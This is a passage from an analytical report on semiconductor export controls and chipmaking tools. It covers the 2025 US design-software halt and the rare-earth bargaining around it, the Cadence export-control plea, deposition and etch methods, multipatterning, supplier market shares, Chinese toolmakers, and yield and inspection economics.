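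Neither company has given up on China. In August 2026, Synopsys still assumed in its financial targets that export restrictions would not change (Synopsys, 2026). In October, the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to build a version of its AI design tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. Washington would find it harder to cut off access to a model hosted by a Chinese partner than to one that runs on OpenAI's servers.

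### The exchange for rare earths

The letters came during a trade war. In April 2025, China answered new American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. Carmakers need these magnets for electric motors and many smaller parts, and China makes about 90% of the world's supply. On May 12, in Geneva, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend its countermeasures. But magnet shipments stayed low, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

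American officials accused China of breaking the Geneva deal, and in late May they restricted several exports, including design software, ethane, jet engine parts and some chemicals. After talks in London on June 9 and 10, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had imposed some measures because rare earths were not arriving from China, and that it would remove them as China approved licenses. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the military risk BIS had cited in the letters, since that risk had not changed by July 2.

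One reading is that the United States successfully used the software restriction as leverage to get China to export more magnets. According to Chinese customs data, magnet exports rose from about 1,200 tonnes in May to 3,200 in June and 5,600 in July. In return, the United States gave up a restriction that had not existed two months earlier, and its software firms lost little revenue. On this view, a supplier country can quickly impose a broad control, lift it in exchange for an easing of the other side's restriction, and otherwise end up about where it started.

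The opposing reading is that Washington couldn't keep the control in place long enough for it to matter. China had more time, because the magnet shortage stopped production lines within weeks, while most Chinese designers could have worked for months with the license keys they had. China also kept its export licensing system and could tighten it again. It had separate leverage over Synopsys, which needed approval from China's competition regulator for its $35 billion purchase of Ansys. Ghazi went to China six times that quarter to work on the deal, and the regulator approved it in mid-July, within two weeks of the control's withdrawal. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is harder to put pressure on a country through a supplier that needs something from it.

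The second reading fits what happened next somewhat better. In October 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. President Trump responded by threatening export controls on "any and all critical software" from November 1. The two governments reached another truce at the end of October, in which China suspended the new controls for a year, and the American software controls never took effect. Washington evidently still thought the threat was worth making. But the experience of May had not deterred China from escalating, and the threat was probably less frightening the second time because China had already seen it withdrawn once.

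The software's contribution to either deal is impossible to determine because tariffs, ethane and jet engines were also under negotiation. Both deals also concerned trade flows that China could restore with little harm to itself. Getting a government to accept limits on something it considers vital to its security would be much harder, and a six-week halt provides almost no evidence about whether software restrictions could achieve that.

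### What Chinese firms did

Shares in Chinese design software firms jumped when the news broke, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Investors had some reason to expect customers to switch to Chinese tools. According to Caixin Global's chronology, Huawei and several domestic partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above by March 2023, so customers designing older kinds of chip had a domestic alternative.

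The sales figures show no rush to domestic tools. Empyrean's revenue was only about 8% higher in 2025 than in 2024. The company dropped its attempt to buy Xpeedic a week after the halt ended, and the purchases now filling the gaps in its range came more than a year later. Li describes the drive for a complete domestic set of tools as gathering pace in November 2026, but by then it had many causes besides the six-week halt in 2025.

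Revenue may be a poor measure of this response, though, because a designer worried about losing access to American tools can test a Chinese one alongside them for years before paying much for it, with little effect on American suppliers' sales. Huawei and Phlexing were already working together before the halt, but it can only have strengthened their reasons for doing so. The halt was a poor result for American policy because it was too short to deny China much, yet it reminded every customer that their access could be cut off.

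### Enforcement and the Cadence plea

On July 28, 2025, less than four weeks after the halt ended, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The buyer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. BIS (2025) reports that the company admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied organizations that build supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programs.

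Cadence's subsidiary sold or lent design tools and circuit blocks to the university under the alias Central South CAD Center. In its order, BIS counted 56 violations between 2015 and 2020. Some of the products fell under 3D991 and 3E991, the categories also covered by the May 2025 letters. The sales totaled $45.3 million, and the customer later passed products on to a third party in China, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Cadence agreed to annual audits and expected to pay about $141 million, roughly three times the value of the sales and less than 3% of its 2025 revenue.

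The case suggests that controls on particular customers are weak. They depend on the seller trying to find out who is behind an order and succeeding, and here the people closest to the customer knew and sold anyway. Nearly ten years passed between the first violation and the plea. A ban on a whole country is simpler to enforce, because a supplier that blocks every account in China doesn't have to distinguish a military university from a design firm. Chinese companies can still get around such a ban through offices abroad. When an investor at the June conference asked Campbell about Chinese subsidiaries that might move design work to Singapore or the Middle East, he said Synopsys was still asking the Commerce Department how to treat such cases.

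## Deposition, etch and the other process tools

A fab builds a chip one film at a time, mostly by deposition and etch. When a fab without EUV scanners uses multipatterning instead, it needs more of both steps.

### Adding a film

Methods of deposition differ mostly in how evenly they cover a surface that isn't flat.

In physical vapor deposition (PVD), argon ions bombard a disc of pure metal in a vacuum chamber and knock atoms loose, which travel to the wafer and stick to it. PVD is fast and produces very pure films, but the atoms travel in roughly straight lines, so they coat flat surfaces well but the walls of deep holes poorly. Fabs use PVD mainly for thin metal layers, such as the lining that stops the copper in a wire from spreading into the insulator around it.

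In chemical vapor deposition (CVD), gases react on the hot surface of the wafer and leave a solid film. Silane and ammonia, for example, leave silicon nitride. The film covers the surface better because gas reaches places that a stream of atoms would miss. Many of these reactions need so much heat that they would damage wiring already on the wafer. Plasma-enhanced CVD (PECVD) uses an electric field to break up the gas molecules, so the wafer can stay cooler. The film still grows faster where more gas arrives, so a narrow hole can close at the top before it has filled.

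Atomic layer deposition (ALD) avoids this problem by splitting the reaction into a cycle of four steps:

1. The tool lets in a precursor, a gas whose molecules stick to the surface but not to each other. Once they occupy every available site, no more can stick.
2. An inert gas purges the leftover precursor from the chamber.
3. The tool lets in a reactant, which converts the attached molecules into a solid and leaves a surface that the precursor can stick to again.
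4. The inert gas purges the chamber a second time.

For aluminum oxide, the precursor is trimethylaluminum and the reactant is water vapor. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nm, less than a full layer, because the bulky precursor molecules block some of the sites. A 10 nm film therefore needs about 100 cycles. At three seconds a cycle, that takes five minutes, while CVD might need a few seconds. In return, the fab can set the thickness by counting cycles, and the walls and floor of a deep hole get the same film as the top, as long as each step lasts long enough for the gas to reach the bottom.

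Epitaxy grows a crystal film whose atoms line up with those of the crystal underneath. Fabs use it to grow the alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium in a gate-all-around transistor. It requires an extremely clean surface, because a flaw in one layer can spread into the layers above. Applied Materials (2025) advertises an epitaxy system for 2 nm chips as producing uniform layers without voids, so competing tools presumably have trouble with both.

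### Removing part of it

A liquid generally dissolves a film in all directions. As it cuts 10 nm down, it also cuts about 10 nm sideways, enough to remove a line 10 nm wide. Fabs therefore etch fine features with a plasma.

Radio-frequency power breaks a gas such as chlorine into electrically charged ions and uncharged, highly reactive fragments called radicals. The radicals drift in every direction and bond with atoms on the surface. A voltage pulls the ions straight down onto the surface, where their energy drives the reaction and ejects the products as gas. Radicals and ions together can etch many times faster than either alone. Since the walls of a hole receive radicals but few ions, the hole deepens much faster than it widens. Many recipes also coat the hole with a protective polymer, which the ions clear from the bottom but leave on the walls.

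An etch also has to stop in the right place. Selectivity is the ratio of the speeds at which a recipe removes two materials. With a selectivity of 20 to 1, etching 100 nm of film removes 5 nm of the mask that protects the rest.

Deep, narrow holes are the hardest to etch. A hole 100 nm wide and 8 micrometers deep has an aspect ratio (depth divided by width) of 80 to 1. Radicals bounce off the walls, and many react before they reach the bottom. Ions that arrive at a slight angle hit the walls too, and electric charge building up there deflects others. The waste gas has to leave by the same route. Etching therefore slows as the hole deepens, and narrow holes etch more slowly than wide ones on the same wafer. If the tool runs until the narrow holes are finished, only good selectivity keeps it from etching through the layer below the wide ones.

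Toolmakers compete to solve this problem. Applied Materials' *Precision from the Bottom Up* describes an etcher with ten times the previous exposure to reactants, so that they completely cover the bottom of deep features. Tokyo Electron instead chills the wafer, which keeps more of the reactant on the surfaces inside the hole. The trade newspaper China Electronics News reports that chilling raises the speed of deep etching 2.5 times and cuts electricity use by 43%.

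Conductor and dielectric etch need different tools. Conductor etch, which shapes fins, gates and some wires, usually uses chlorine or bromine and fairly gentle ions, because the exact profile matters most. Dielectric etch makes the holes that connect layers of wiring and the very deep holes in memory chips. It needs fluorine-carbon gases and much more energetic ions to break the strong bonds in materials such as silicon oxide. A firm that is good at one may have little to offer in the other.

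Atomic layer etch is roughly ALD in reverse. Chlorine bonds with the top layer of silicon atoms and loosens it, and the tool purges the leftover gas. Argon ions then strike the surface with enough energy to remove the loosened layer but not the plain silicon beneath, and a second purge completes the cycle. The method is slow, so fabs reserve it for places where even a nanometer of damage would matter. In 2021, Khan and colleagues listed atomic layer etch tools, advanced deposition tools and some ion implanters among the equipment in which China had little or no capability.

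### From an 80 nm pattern to a 20 nm one

In multipatterning, deposition and etch help form patterns too fine for a scanner to print in one exposure. For example, a fab with DUV scanners might need parallel lines with a pitch (the distance from one line to the next) of 20 nm. The smallest pitch a DUV scanner can print in one exposure is about 72 nm, and 80 nm is more practical. Self-aligned quadruple patterning can reach 20 nm because it uses the thickness of a film to set the spacing between lines.

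| Step | What the fab does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposits two sacrificial layers on top of the film it wants to pattern | A flat stack |
| 2 | Prints lines and etches them into the upper sacrificial layer | Lines 30 nm wide, every 80 nm |
| 3 | Coats everything with 10 nm of another material by ALD | Film on the tops and sides of the lines and on the floor between them |
| 4 | Etches straight down until only the film on the sides remains | A 10 nm "spacer" on each side of every line |
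| 5 | Etches away the original lines | Spacers every 40 nm |
| 6 | Uses the spacers as a mask to etch the lower sacrificial layer | Lines 10 nm wide, every 40 nm |
| 7 | Repeats steps 3 to 5 on the new lines | Spacers 10 nm wide, every 20 nm |
| 8 | Uses these spacers as a mask to etch the film itself | Lines 10 nm wide, every 20 nm |

If a scanner could print the 20 nm pattern directly, the fab would need only the last etch. Quadruple patterning adds four depositions (two sacrificial layers and two coats of spacer material) and six etches, not counting cleaning. The spacers also form closed loops around the original lines, so the fab has to print and etch at least one more pattern to cut the loops into separate lines.

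EUV doesn't remove all of this work. A 20 nm pitch is the theoretical limit of a standard EUV scanner, so to make one in practice, a fab would print at about 40 nm and double the pattern once, with two extra depositions and three extra etches. But many layers of a 7 nm or 5 nm chip have pitches of 30 to 40 nm or more. Unlike DUV, EUV can print most of those in one exposure.

A DUV-only fab has to buy many more etchers to handle the extra steps. In round numbers, a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month and uses quadruple patterning on ten layers needs 3 million more etch passes a month. If one etch machine handles 60 wafers an hour and runs 600 hours a month, it can do 36,000 passes, so the fab needs about 83 more machines.

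It also needs better ones. In the finished pattern, each 80 nm stretch contains four lines and four gaps. Two of the gaps are as wide as the first spacer. The third is the printed line minus two second spacers, or 30 − 20 = 10 nm. The fourth is what remains of the 80 nm after subtracting the printed line, two first spacers and two second spacers, or 80 − 30 − 20 − 20 = 10 nm. If both films come out at 11 nm instead of 10, the gaps become 11, 11, 8 and 6 nm, so a 10% error in film thickness makes the narrowest gap 40% too small. To hold that gap to within 4%, the fab has to control both films to 0.1 nm, about one ALD cycle, and the etches that shape the spacers have to be equally precise.

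A country that withholds EUV scanners but sells advanced deposition and etch tools supplies the means to work around its own restriction. If it withholds those tools too, each restriction makes the other more effective.

### Chips that grow upward

Multipatterning is one source of demand for deposition and etch tools. Chipmakers are also building transistors and memory cells upward, and most of the added difficulty is in those two steps.

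Chipmakers use atomic layer deposition (ALD) to fill the gaps of about 10 nm between the sheets of a gate-all-around transistor. ASM (2025), the Dutch company that leads the ALD market, estimates that the change from 3 nm FinFETs to the first gate-all-around chips enlarged the market for its products by $400 million for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. It expects the 1.4 nm generation to add another $450 million to $500 million. ASM gave these estimates to investors and had an incentive to be optimistic, but the transistor's structure does require more ALD.

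Removing the silicon-germanium between the sheets requires a tool that etches sideways without removing the silicon. According to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026), Tokyo Electron has 100% of this market, which the note calls gate-all-around isotropic etch. Tokyo Electron commissioned the note, and Lam Research and Applied Materials also sell selective etchers, so the figure may cover only a narrow set of steps.

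Other steps have become harder too. In February 2026, Applied Materials (2026) introduced an etcher that controls the shape of trenches to about a tenth of a nanometer, a treatment that smooths the silicon sheets, and an ALD system that makes transistor contacts from molybdenum instead of tungsten. Later processing steps also gradually wear down the insulation in the trenches between transistors. To protect it, Applied has a tool that deposits nitride selectively, from the bottom of the trench up, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Applied Materials introduces deposition systems for Angstrom era logic chips*.

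FinFET recipes became more alike across fabs over time, but Futurum Group's *Applied Materials Arms Chipmakers for the GAA Era With Angstrom-Class Tools* finds that the leading foundries are now choosing different sheet spacings and gate metals. Bala Haran, a vice president at Applied, attributes the differences at 2 nm overwhelmingly to materials rather than to scanner resolution, though his company sells materials tools and benefits from that view. If recipes are diverging, a newcomer has to work with each fab separately because it can't learn one standard process and sell it to everyone.

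Memory is the clearest example of a limit outside lithography. 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and data centers, stores data in cells stacked on top of each other. The fab deposits hundreds of alternating films, etches holes roughly 100 nm wide through the whole stack, and lines each hole with more films. DUV scanners can easily print holes of that size, but it is hard to etch billions of them uniformly, each as wide at the bottom as at the top.

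Later in the process, the fab has to separate the metal layers that control the cells, which is hard to do evenly from top to bottom with liquid etchants. Applied Materials (2026) launched a dry etcher for molybdenum layers in June, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Applied Materials launches deposition and etch systems for 3D chip scaling* reports that it is already in high-volume use. Losing access to these tools could matter more to China's YMTC, which makes 3D NAND, than losing access to EUV. Li (2026) reports that YMTC wants 70% of its tools to be domestic but still depends on foreign ones for advanced NAND.

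DRAM, the working memory of computers, is moving in the same direction. ASM expects a denser cell layout and the adoption of FinFETs in DRAM's control circuits to add $400 million to $450 million to its market per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in an AI system, is a stack of DRAM chips connected by copper columns. To make a column, a fab etches a hole deep into the silicon, coats it with an insulator and a metal lining, fills it with copper by electroplating, and polishes the surface flat. Applied Materials' products for AI chips include new systems for deposition, plating and polishing (Converge Digest, 2026). Lam Research raised its market forecast in July, citing AI demand in memory, advanced logic and packaging (Chen, 2026, *Lam Research raises WFE outlook as AI drives NAND, DRAM, advanced packaging demand*).

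### The suppliers and their shares

No single source covers every tool. The best recent figures are CSET's for 2024. Quartr's *ASM International (ASM) Investor Day 2025 summary* (2025) adds ASM's own estimates, and Lin's figures are older but cover smaller categories.

| Tool | Leading suppliers | Share of world sales | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVD | Applied Materials; NAURA (China) | US firms 86%, Chinese 10% | CSET, 2024 |
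| CVD | Applied Materials, Lam Research; Piotech (China) | US firms 78%, Chinese 7% | CSET, 2024 |
| ALD | ASM (Netherlands) | ASM over 55%, Chinese firms under 1% | Quartr and CSET, 2024 |
| Epitaxy | Applied Materials, ASM | ASM 25% | Quartr, 2024 |
| Batch furnaces | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Japanese firms 84% | Lin, about 2021 |
| Copper plating | Applied Materials, Lam Research | US firms 100% | Lin, about 2021 |
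| Dry etch | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | US firms 59%, Japanese 29%, Chinese 11% | CSET, 2024 |
| Wet etch and cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research | Screen and Tokyo Electron 72%, Lam 16% | Lin, about 2021 |
| Polishing | Applied Materials; Hwatsing (China) | US firms 60% | CSET, 2024 |
| Coater/developers | Tokyo Electron | 91% | Envalith, 2025 |

The leaders' shares have shifted a little since. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron at 23% of dry etch in 2025, about one percentage point less than the year before. Castellano (2026) reports in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* that Lam Research gained share in its markets that year, while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost some. Castellano also warns that Applied's presentations tend to overstate its position. The same caution applies to the product claims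 above.

American firms lead in most kinds of deposition, but the Dutch company ASM sells more than half of the tools for ALD, the most precise kind. ASM is separate from ASML, which it co-founded in 1984. It is also small. It values the whole market for single-wafer ALD tools, which process one wafer at a time, at $3.0 billion in 2024 and expects $5.1 billion to $6.1 billion by 2030. The United States therefore needs Dutch cooperation on ALD as well as lithography. Cooperating would be expensive for ASM, which got more than 30% of its 2025 revenue from equipment sales in China, according to ASM (2026).

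Ion implanters shoot charged atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, into the silicon. The voltage sets how deep they go, and the beam current sets how many arrive per second. The fab then heats the wafer briefly to repair the damage to the crystal. The main suppliers of implanters are American firms, chiefly Applied Materials and Axcelis.

Polishing machines press the wafer against a rotating pad wet with an abrasive chemical mixture. Each wafer is polished dozens of times. Cleaning machines remove particles and residues between steps, either one wafer at a time or in batches. Mizuho Bank found that Japanese firms dominated both kinds in 2022. Dry strippers, which remove used photoresist with a plasma, are the only tools here in which Chinese-owned firms share first place, and the leading supplier is Chinese-owned Mattson. The world spent only about $300 million on dry strippers in 2024, compared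 with $18.5 billion on dry etch tools.

Coater/developers spread photoresist on the wafer, bake it and rinse it. The photoresist has to be almost perfectly even across the wafer, and small differences in baking temperature change the width of the printed lines. The machine connects directly to the scanner, so when it stops, the far more expensive scanner stops too. According to China Electronics News, Tokyo Electron had 100% of the market for coater/developers that work with EUV scanners in 2024.

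### Why these tools are hard to copy

A competitor can buy an etch tool, take it apart and measure every component, but it would still have to build a chamber that processes a 300 mm wafer uniformly. Plasma behaves differently near the edge, where the wafer ends and the electric field bends. The outermost centimeter makes up 13% of the wafer's area.

The process recipe is harder to get than the hardware. It sets the pressure, gas flows, power, temperature and time, often with several changes during a single etch. A good recipe depends on the films deposited earlier and the steps that follow, so one that works in one fab may fail in another. Toolmakers and fabs develop recipes together, and they learn much of what they know from failed wafers. Envalith notes that a Taiwanese court fined Tokyo Electron's local subsidiary NT$150 million over the unauthorized acquisition of TSMC trade secrets,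 though the company denied organizational involvement. Knowledge of a leading fab's process is evidently valuable even to one of the world's largest toolmakers.

Every wafer leaves some residue on the tool's chamber walls, and the residue changes how many radicals the walls absorb. Without the right cleaning routine, the thousandth wafer comes out differently from the first.

Chambers also have to match one another. If the 83 etch machines in the earlier example have four chambers each, the fab has 332 chambers and needs to be able to send a wafer to any of them. A toolmaker that has demonstrated one excellent chamber must still be able to build hundreds that behave alike to sell to a fab in volume, and its suppliers must make parts to the same tolerances year after year.

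All of this makes tool qualification slow. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip tools* reports that qualifying a new etch or deposition tool on a leading-edge line usually takes 18 to 24 months. The fab checks whether the tool can make a good wafer, and also checks reliability, particles, drift and speed over long runs. Yin Zhiyao, who founded and runs the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, says that even new systems from the largest foreign suppliers need two or three years of tuning at leading fabs.

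Experience in one kind of etch doesn't guarantee success in another. Tokyo Electron sells nearly a quarter of the world's dry etch tools, yet it had 0% of the market for etching the deep channel holes in 3D NAND, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* (2026). The company hopes its low-temperature etcher will win some of that work from 2026. Since Tokyo Electron has struggled to enter this market despite its experience, money and access to customers, a Chinese firm will probably find it even harder.

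A newcomer also needs production data from an advanced fab to improve its tool, but the fab doesn't want to risk production on a tool that still needs improving. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs as the critical barrier to Chinese tools at advanced nodes. As with design software, export controls weaken this barrier by giving Chinese customers a reason to try domestic tools.

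### What Chinese tools can do

Chinese tools can now handle much of the deposition, etching, cleaning and polishing for older chips. At 7 nm they do some of the work, but probably little of the atomic layer deposition (ALD) or the finest etching. For gate-all-around chips they are only starting customer trials. These limits are uncertain because companies announce deliveries but seldom announce that a tool has passed qualification. Yole Group also describes a significant information gap for companies outside China, and CSET's sales data exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use.

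Etch is the strongest area. AMEC's etchers were already used in TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes when Lin wrote, though not for the finest features, such as complex transistor structures. A 5 nm chip has many etch steps with loose tolerances, and a tool can qualify for those while still being far from qualifying for the gate, a distinction that headlines about "5 nm tools" usually omit.

AMEC has since widened its range. By August 2026 it had developed 26 kinds of plasma etcher and 24 kinds of thin-film tool, and it said both groups had reached atomic-level precision, according to TechNode's *China's AMEC targets more than 100 high-end semiconductor equipment types within five years* (2026). The number of products is weak evidence of how many of them chipmakers use for critical steps. DIGITIMES's *AMEC ships first Primo Menova tool as R&D investment surges 94%* reports that the company delivered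 its first 12-inch metal etcher to a Chinese customer in June 2025.

In October 2026, AMEC shipped its first Primo Domingo, an etcher for gate-all-around transistors and 3D DRAM. *AMEC liefert die erste Ätzanlage für 3D-Chips an einen Kunden in China aus* (Seyfferth, 2026) gives a figure of 700 to 1, presumably the selectivity between silicon-germanium and silicon. If so, the tool would remove only about 0.03 nm of silicon while cutting 20 nm sideways into the silicon-germanium, which would be excellent, though the figure comes from a laboratory. At the usual pace, the tool would finish qualification between April and October 2028, but only if the customer has a gate-all-around process stable enough to test it on.

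Deposition is more uneven. NAURA's PVD tools and Piotech's CVD tools have won real business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) describes Piotech's PECVD and ALD systems as tools for advanced packaging, compound semiconductors and memory, a list that omits leading-edge logic.

Chinese firms gained no share of the ALD market between 2019 and 2024. In 2024, they held less than 1% of the roughly $3 billion market, so their sales were under $30 million, enough for perhaps a dozen machines. Since SMIC's 7 nm process almost certainly relies on ALD for its spacers, most of the tools used to make them that year were presumably foreign. The low share may partly reflect a lack of demand, because only advanced fabs need much ALD and the few in China already had foreign tools. The chemistry is publicly known, so if those fabs lose access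 to ASM and its competitors, Chinese ALD sales could rise quickly from this small base, as Chinese sales in other kinds of deposition already have.

The state-run China Daily (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that domestic tools cover almost every stage of chipmaking and that Chinese fabs use them widely, with lithography as the exception. This is compatible with TrendForce's more cautious finding that the leading Chinese firms have early tools capable of 7 nm, because suppliers can offer tools for every stage long before fabs use them for the hardest steps.

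Until recently, Chinese firms made only the less advanced kinds of coater/developers. In September 2026 Hefei Kaiyue, a company that began by servicing other firms' equipment, delivered a machine called Rubi 3 to a large Chinese memory maker. According to ChinaTechNews' *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026), it has up to 24 coating chambers and 80 heating units, processes up to 300 wafers an hour, and works with every type of DUV scanner, including the most advanced. Its rated speed is fast enough to keep up with a modern scanner. The company has not shown that the machine can sustain that speed for months without adding defects, and the customer has not announced that it has qualified the machine.

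Rubi 3 doesn't support EUV, but Chinese fabs can't buy EUV scanners anyway, so Kaiyue only has to match Tokyo Electron's DUV machines to replace it in China. If Kaiyue succeeds, Japan would lose much of the leverage this tool gives it over Chinese fabs, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel would still depend on Tokyo Electron for every EUV line.

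## Metrology and inspection: finding defects and raising yield

A fab with excellent deposition and etch tools can still make few good chips, because one particle in the wrong place can ruin a chip. Fabs buy metrology tools to measure features and inspection tools to find defects. They use both to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. High yield is much harder to achieve on a large AI chip than on a small phone chip.

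### How defects turn into lost chips

Suppose that killer defects, the ones that stop a chip from working, land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimeter. A chip with an area of A square centimeters catches A × D of them on average. The Poisson formula for random events gives the probability that it catches none:

yield = e^(−A × D)

| Killer defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
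|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 of the AI chips. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 29 of them work. With 0.3, only about 6 do, so each good chip costs about five times as much. The phone chip's yield falls by less than a fifth over the same range. A fab that makes phone chips at a profit may therefore be unable to make AI chips at a reasonable cost.

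Small differences in yield per step matter just as much. If each of 1,000 steps leaves a chip intact 99.99% of the time, about 90% of chips survive all of them. At 99.9% per step, about 37% survive. Quadruple patterning adds ten deposition and etch steps per layer, or 100 steps for ten layers. At 99.9% per step, those extra steps ruin almost a tenth of the chips.

Both calculations simplify a lot. Real defects cluster, so more chips have no defects than the Poisson formula predicts. A scratch, for example, may put 50 defects on two chips and none on their neighbors. A common formula that allows for moderate clustering gives the AI chip a yield of 21% at 0.3 defects per square centimeter, instead of 9%. Designers also include spare circuits. Nvidia's H100 has 144 processor blocks on the silicon, and the main version uses 132. If the AI chip could still work with any single defect, its Poisson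 yield would be 81% at 0.1 defects per square centimeter and 31% at 0.3.

Other simplifications make the formula too optimistic. It leaves out chips that work but run too slowly or too hot, and patterns that print badly on every wafer. The step calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. The numbers are useful for comparing fabs but poor for forecasting what a fab will produce.

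### Searching a whole wafer

An optical inspection tool scans the wafer with ultraviolet or visible light and compares each chip with its neighbors. The chips should be identical, so any difference may be a defect. Bright-field tools collect the light that the surface reflects. Dark-field tools collect only the light that it scatters to the side, so a smooth surface looks black and a particle on it looks bright.

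Many killer defects are about 20 nm across, roughly a tenth of the wavelength of the light an optical inspection tool uses, so the tool can't form an image of them and has to detect a slight change in brightness instead. The light scattered by particles this small is proportional to the sixth power of their diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters 1/64 as much. The circuit pattern also scatters light, and small, harmless irregularities in it can hide a defect. Halving the wavelength makes a particle scatter 16 times as much light.

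Electron-beam tools can resolve much finer detail than optical tools. They sweep a narrow beam of electrons across the wafer and build an image from the electrons the surface gives off. They also find some faults that optical tools miss. For example, if a contact hole stops short of the layer below, the metal in it charges differently from the metal in neighboring holes and looks brighter or darker in the image.

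Electron-beam inspection is much slower than optical inspection. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². An optical tool with pixels 50 nm wide has to read about 28 trillion of them, which takes an hour at 8 billion pixels per second. An electron-beam tool with 5 nm pixels has to read 100 times as many. At 100 million pixels per second, a plausible speed for a single beam, the wafer would take almost 11 months. A stronger beam would be faster, but its electrons would repel each other more and blur the image. Even a tool with 25 beams would need 13 days.

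Fabs therefore search whole wafers with optical tools and use electron beams to inspect small areas where they expect defects. They also use electron beams to take a close-up of each suspicious spot the optical tools find, a step called review. Fabs need both because optical tools often can't show what a defect is, and a fab using only electron beams would find most defects too late.

### Measuring width, thickness and position

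Overlay is how well one layer lines up with the layer below. To measure it, the fab prints small gratings in the lanes between chips, one directly above another. When they line up, they scatter light equally to the left and right. A shift makes one side brighter, and the tool calculates the shift from the difference. Multipatterning makes overlay more important. When a fab cuts one of the 10 nm lines in the quadruple patterning example, with a 10 nm gap on each side, the cut can be off by at most 5 nm in either direction. A larger error leaves part of the line in place or cuts into the next one.

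To measure film thickness, a tool shines polarized light on the wafer. Reflections from the top and bottom of the film combine and change the polarization, and software calculates the thickness that would cause that change. This method can detect differences of less than 0.1 nm, which is about the thickness that one cycle of atomic layer deposition adds.

Scatterometry measures line width from reflected light. The tool illuminates a grating of many identical lines and records how much light the grating reflects at each wavelength. Software then calculates what various line shapes would reflect until it finds a match. This takes seconds and gives the height, width and wall angle of the average line. But two different shapes can produce nearly the same reflection, and an average can hide one bad line. Fabs therefore check the results with electron microscopes that measure individual lines from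 above, and sometimes they cut through a wafer to see the line shapes from the side.

Mask inspection has the highest stakes, because the scanner prints any defect on the mask at every exposure. A scanner can expose at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, or 8.6 cm², so an 8 cm² AI chip takes up a whole mask. One killer defect on that mask ruins every chip on every wafer printed with it. If the mask held eight small chips, the same defect would ruin one chip in eight.

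### From a defect to its cause

Inspection raises yield only when someone removes the cause of the defects it finds. The inspection tool produces a map of suspicious spots. A review microscope photographs a sample of them, and software sorts the defects by type, such as particles, scratches or lines that touch. Engineers then look for the source. A defect in the same place in every exposure points to the mask, while a ring near the wafer's edge often points to an etch or deposition chamber. If the bad wafers went through 40 different machines but have only one chamber in common, that chamber is the most likely source. The engineers clean it or change its recipe, then inspect more wafers to see whether the defect is gone.

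Inspecting wafers during production lets a fab find defects within days. Processing a wafer takes about three months, according to Castellano in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, so a fab that waited for finished chips to fail their electrical tests could find and correct defects only about four times a year.

Suppose each round removes 10% of the remaining defects, starting from 0.3 per square centimeter. After a year of quarterly rounds, the density is 0.20 and the yield of the 8 cm² chip is 21%. With monthly rounds, the density is 0.085 and the yield is 51%. Real fabs run many investigations at once, so the actual pace differs, but a fab that learns more slowly falls further behind each month. The effect is largest when a process is new and has many unknown faults.

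### KLA and its rivals

KLA had 73.8% of metrology and inspection sales in 2025, up from 72.6% in 2024, by Castellano's count. Applied Materials came second with 9.8%. The Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share at about 60%, probably because it defines the market more broadly. Both figures are higher than any single company's share of dry etch.

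Castellano estimates the whole market at $12.9 billion in 2025, about a tenth of spending on wafer equipment. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) reports a lower share for process control, 7.4%, rising to about 9% by 2030. But 7.4% of the $120 billion that KLA estimates for wafer equipment in 2025 is $8.9 billion, less than Castellano's figure for KLA's sales alone. The 7.4% may instead be KLA's share of all equipment spending. Both sources report that process control is growing faster than the overall equipment market.

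| Company | Based in | Main strengths in process control |
|---|---|---|
| KLA | United States | Optical inspection, overlay, film thickness, masks |
| Applied Materials | United States | Electron-beam inspection and review |
| Onto Innovation | United States | Film thickness, line width, packaging |
| Hitachi High-Tech | Japan | Electron microscopes for line width |
| Lasertec | Japan | Inspection of EUV masks |
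| ASML | Netherlands | Overlay, multi-beam inspection |
| Nova | Israel | Film thickness and line width |
| Camtek | Israel | Packaging inspection |

KLA's hardest product to copy is probably its optical inspector for patterned wafers. The best-known models use a laser to keep a small ball of gas hot enough to shine brightly across a wide range of ultraviolet and visible wavelengths. The operator can choose the wavelengths at which a particular defect stands out most from the surrounding pattern. The tool also needs lenses that work at all those wavelengths, a stage that moves the wafer quickly and smoothly, and sensors fast enough to read billions of pixels a second.

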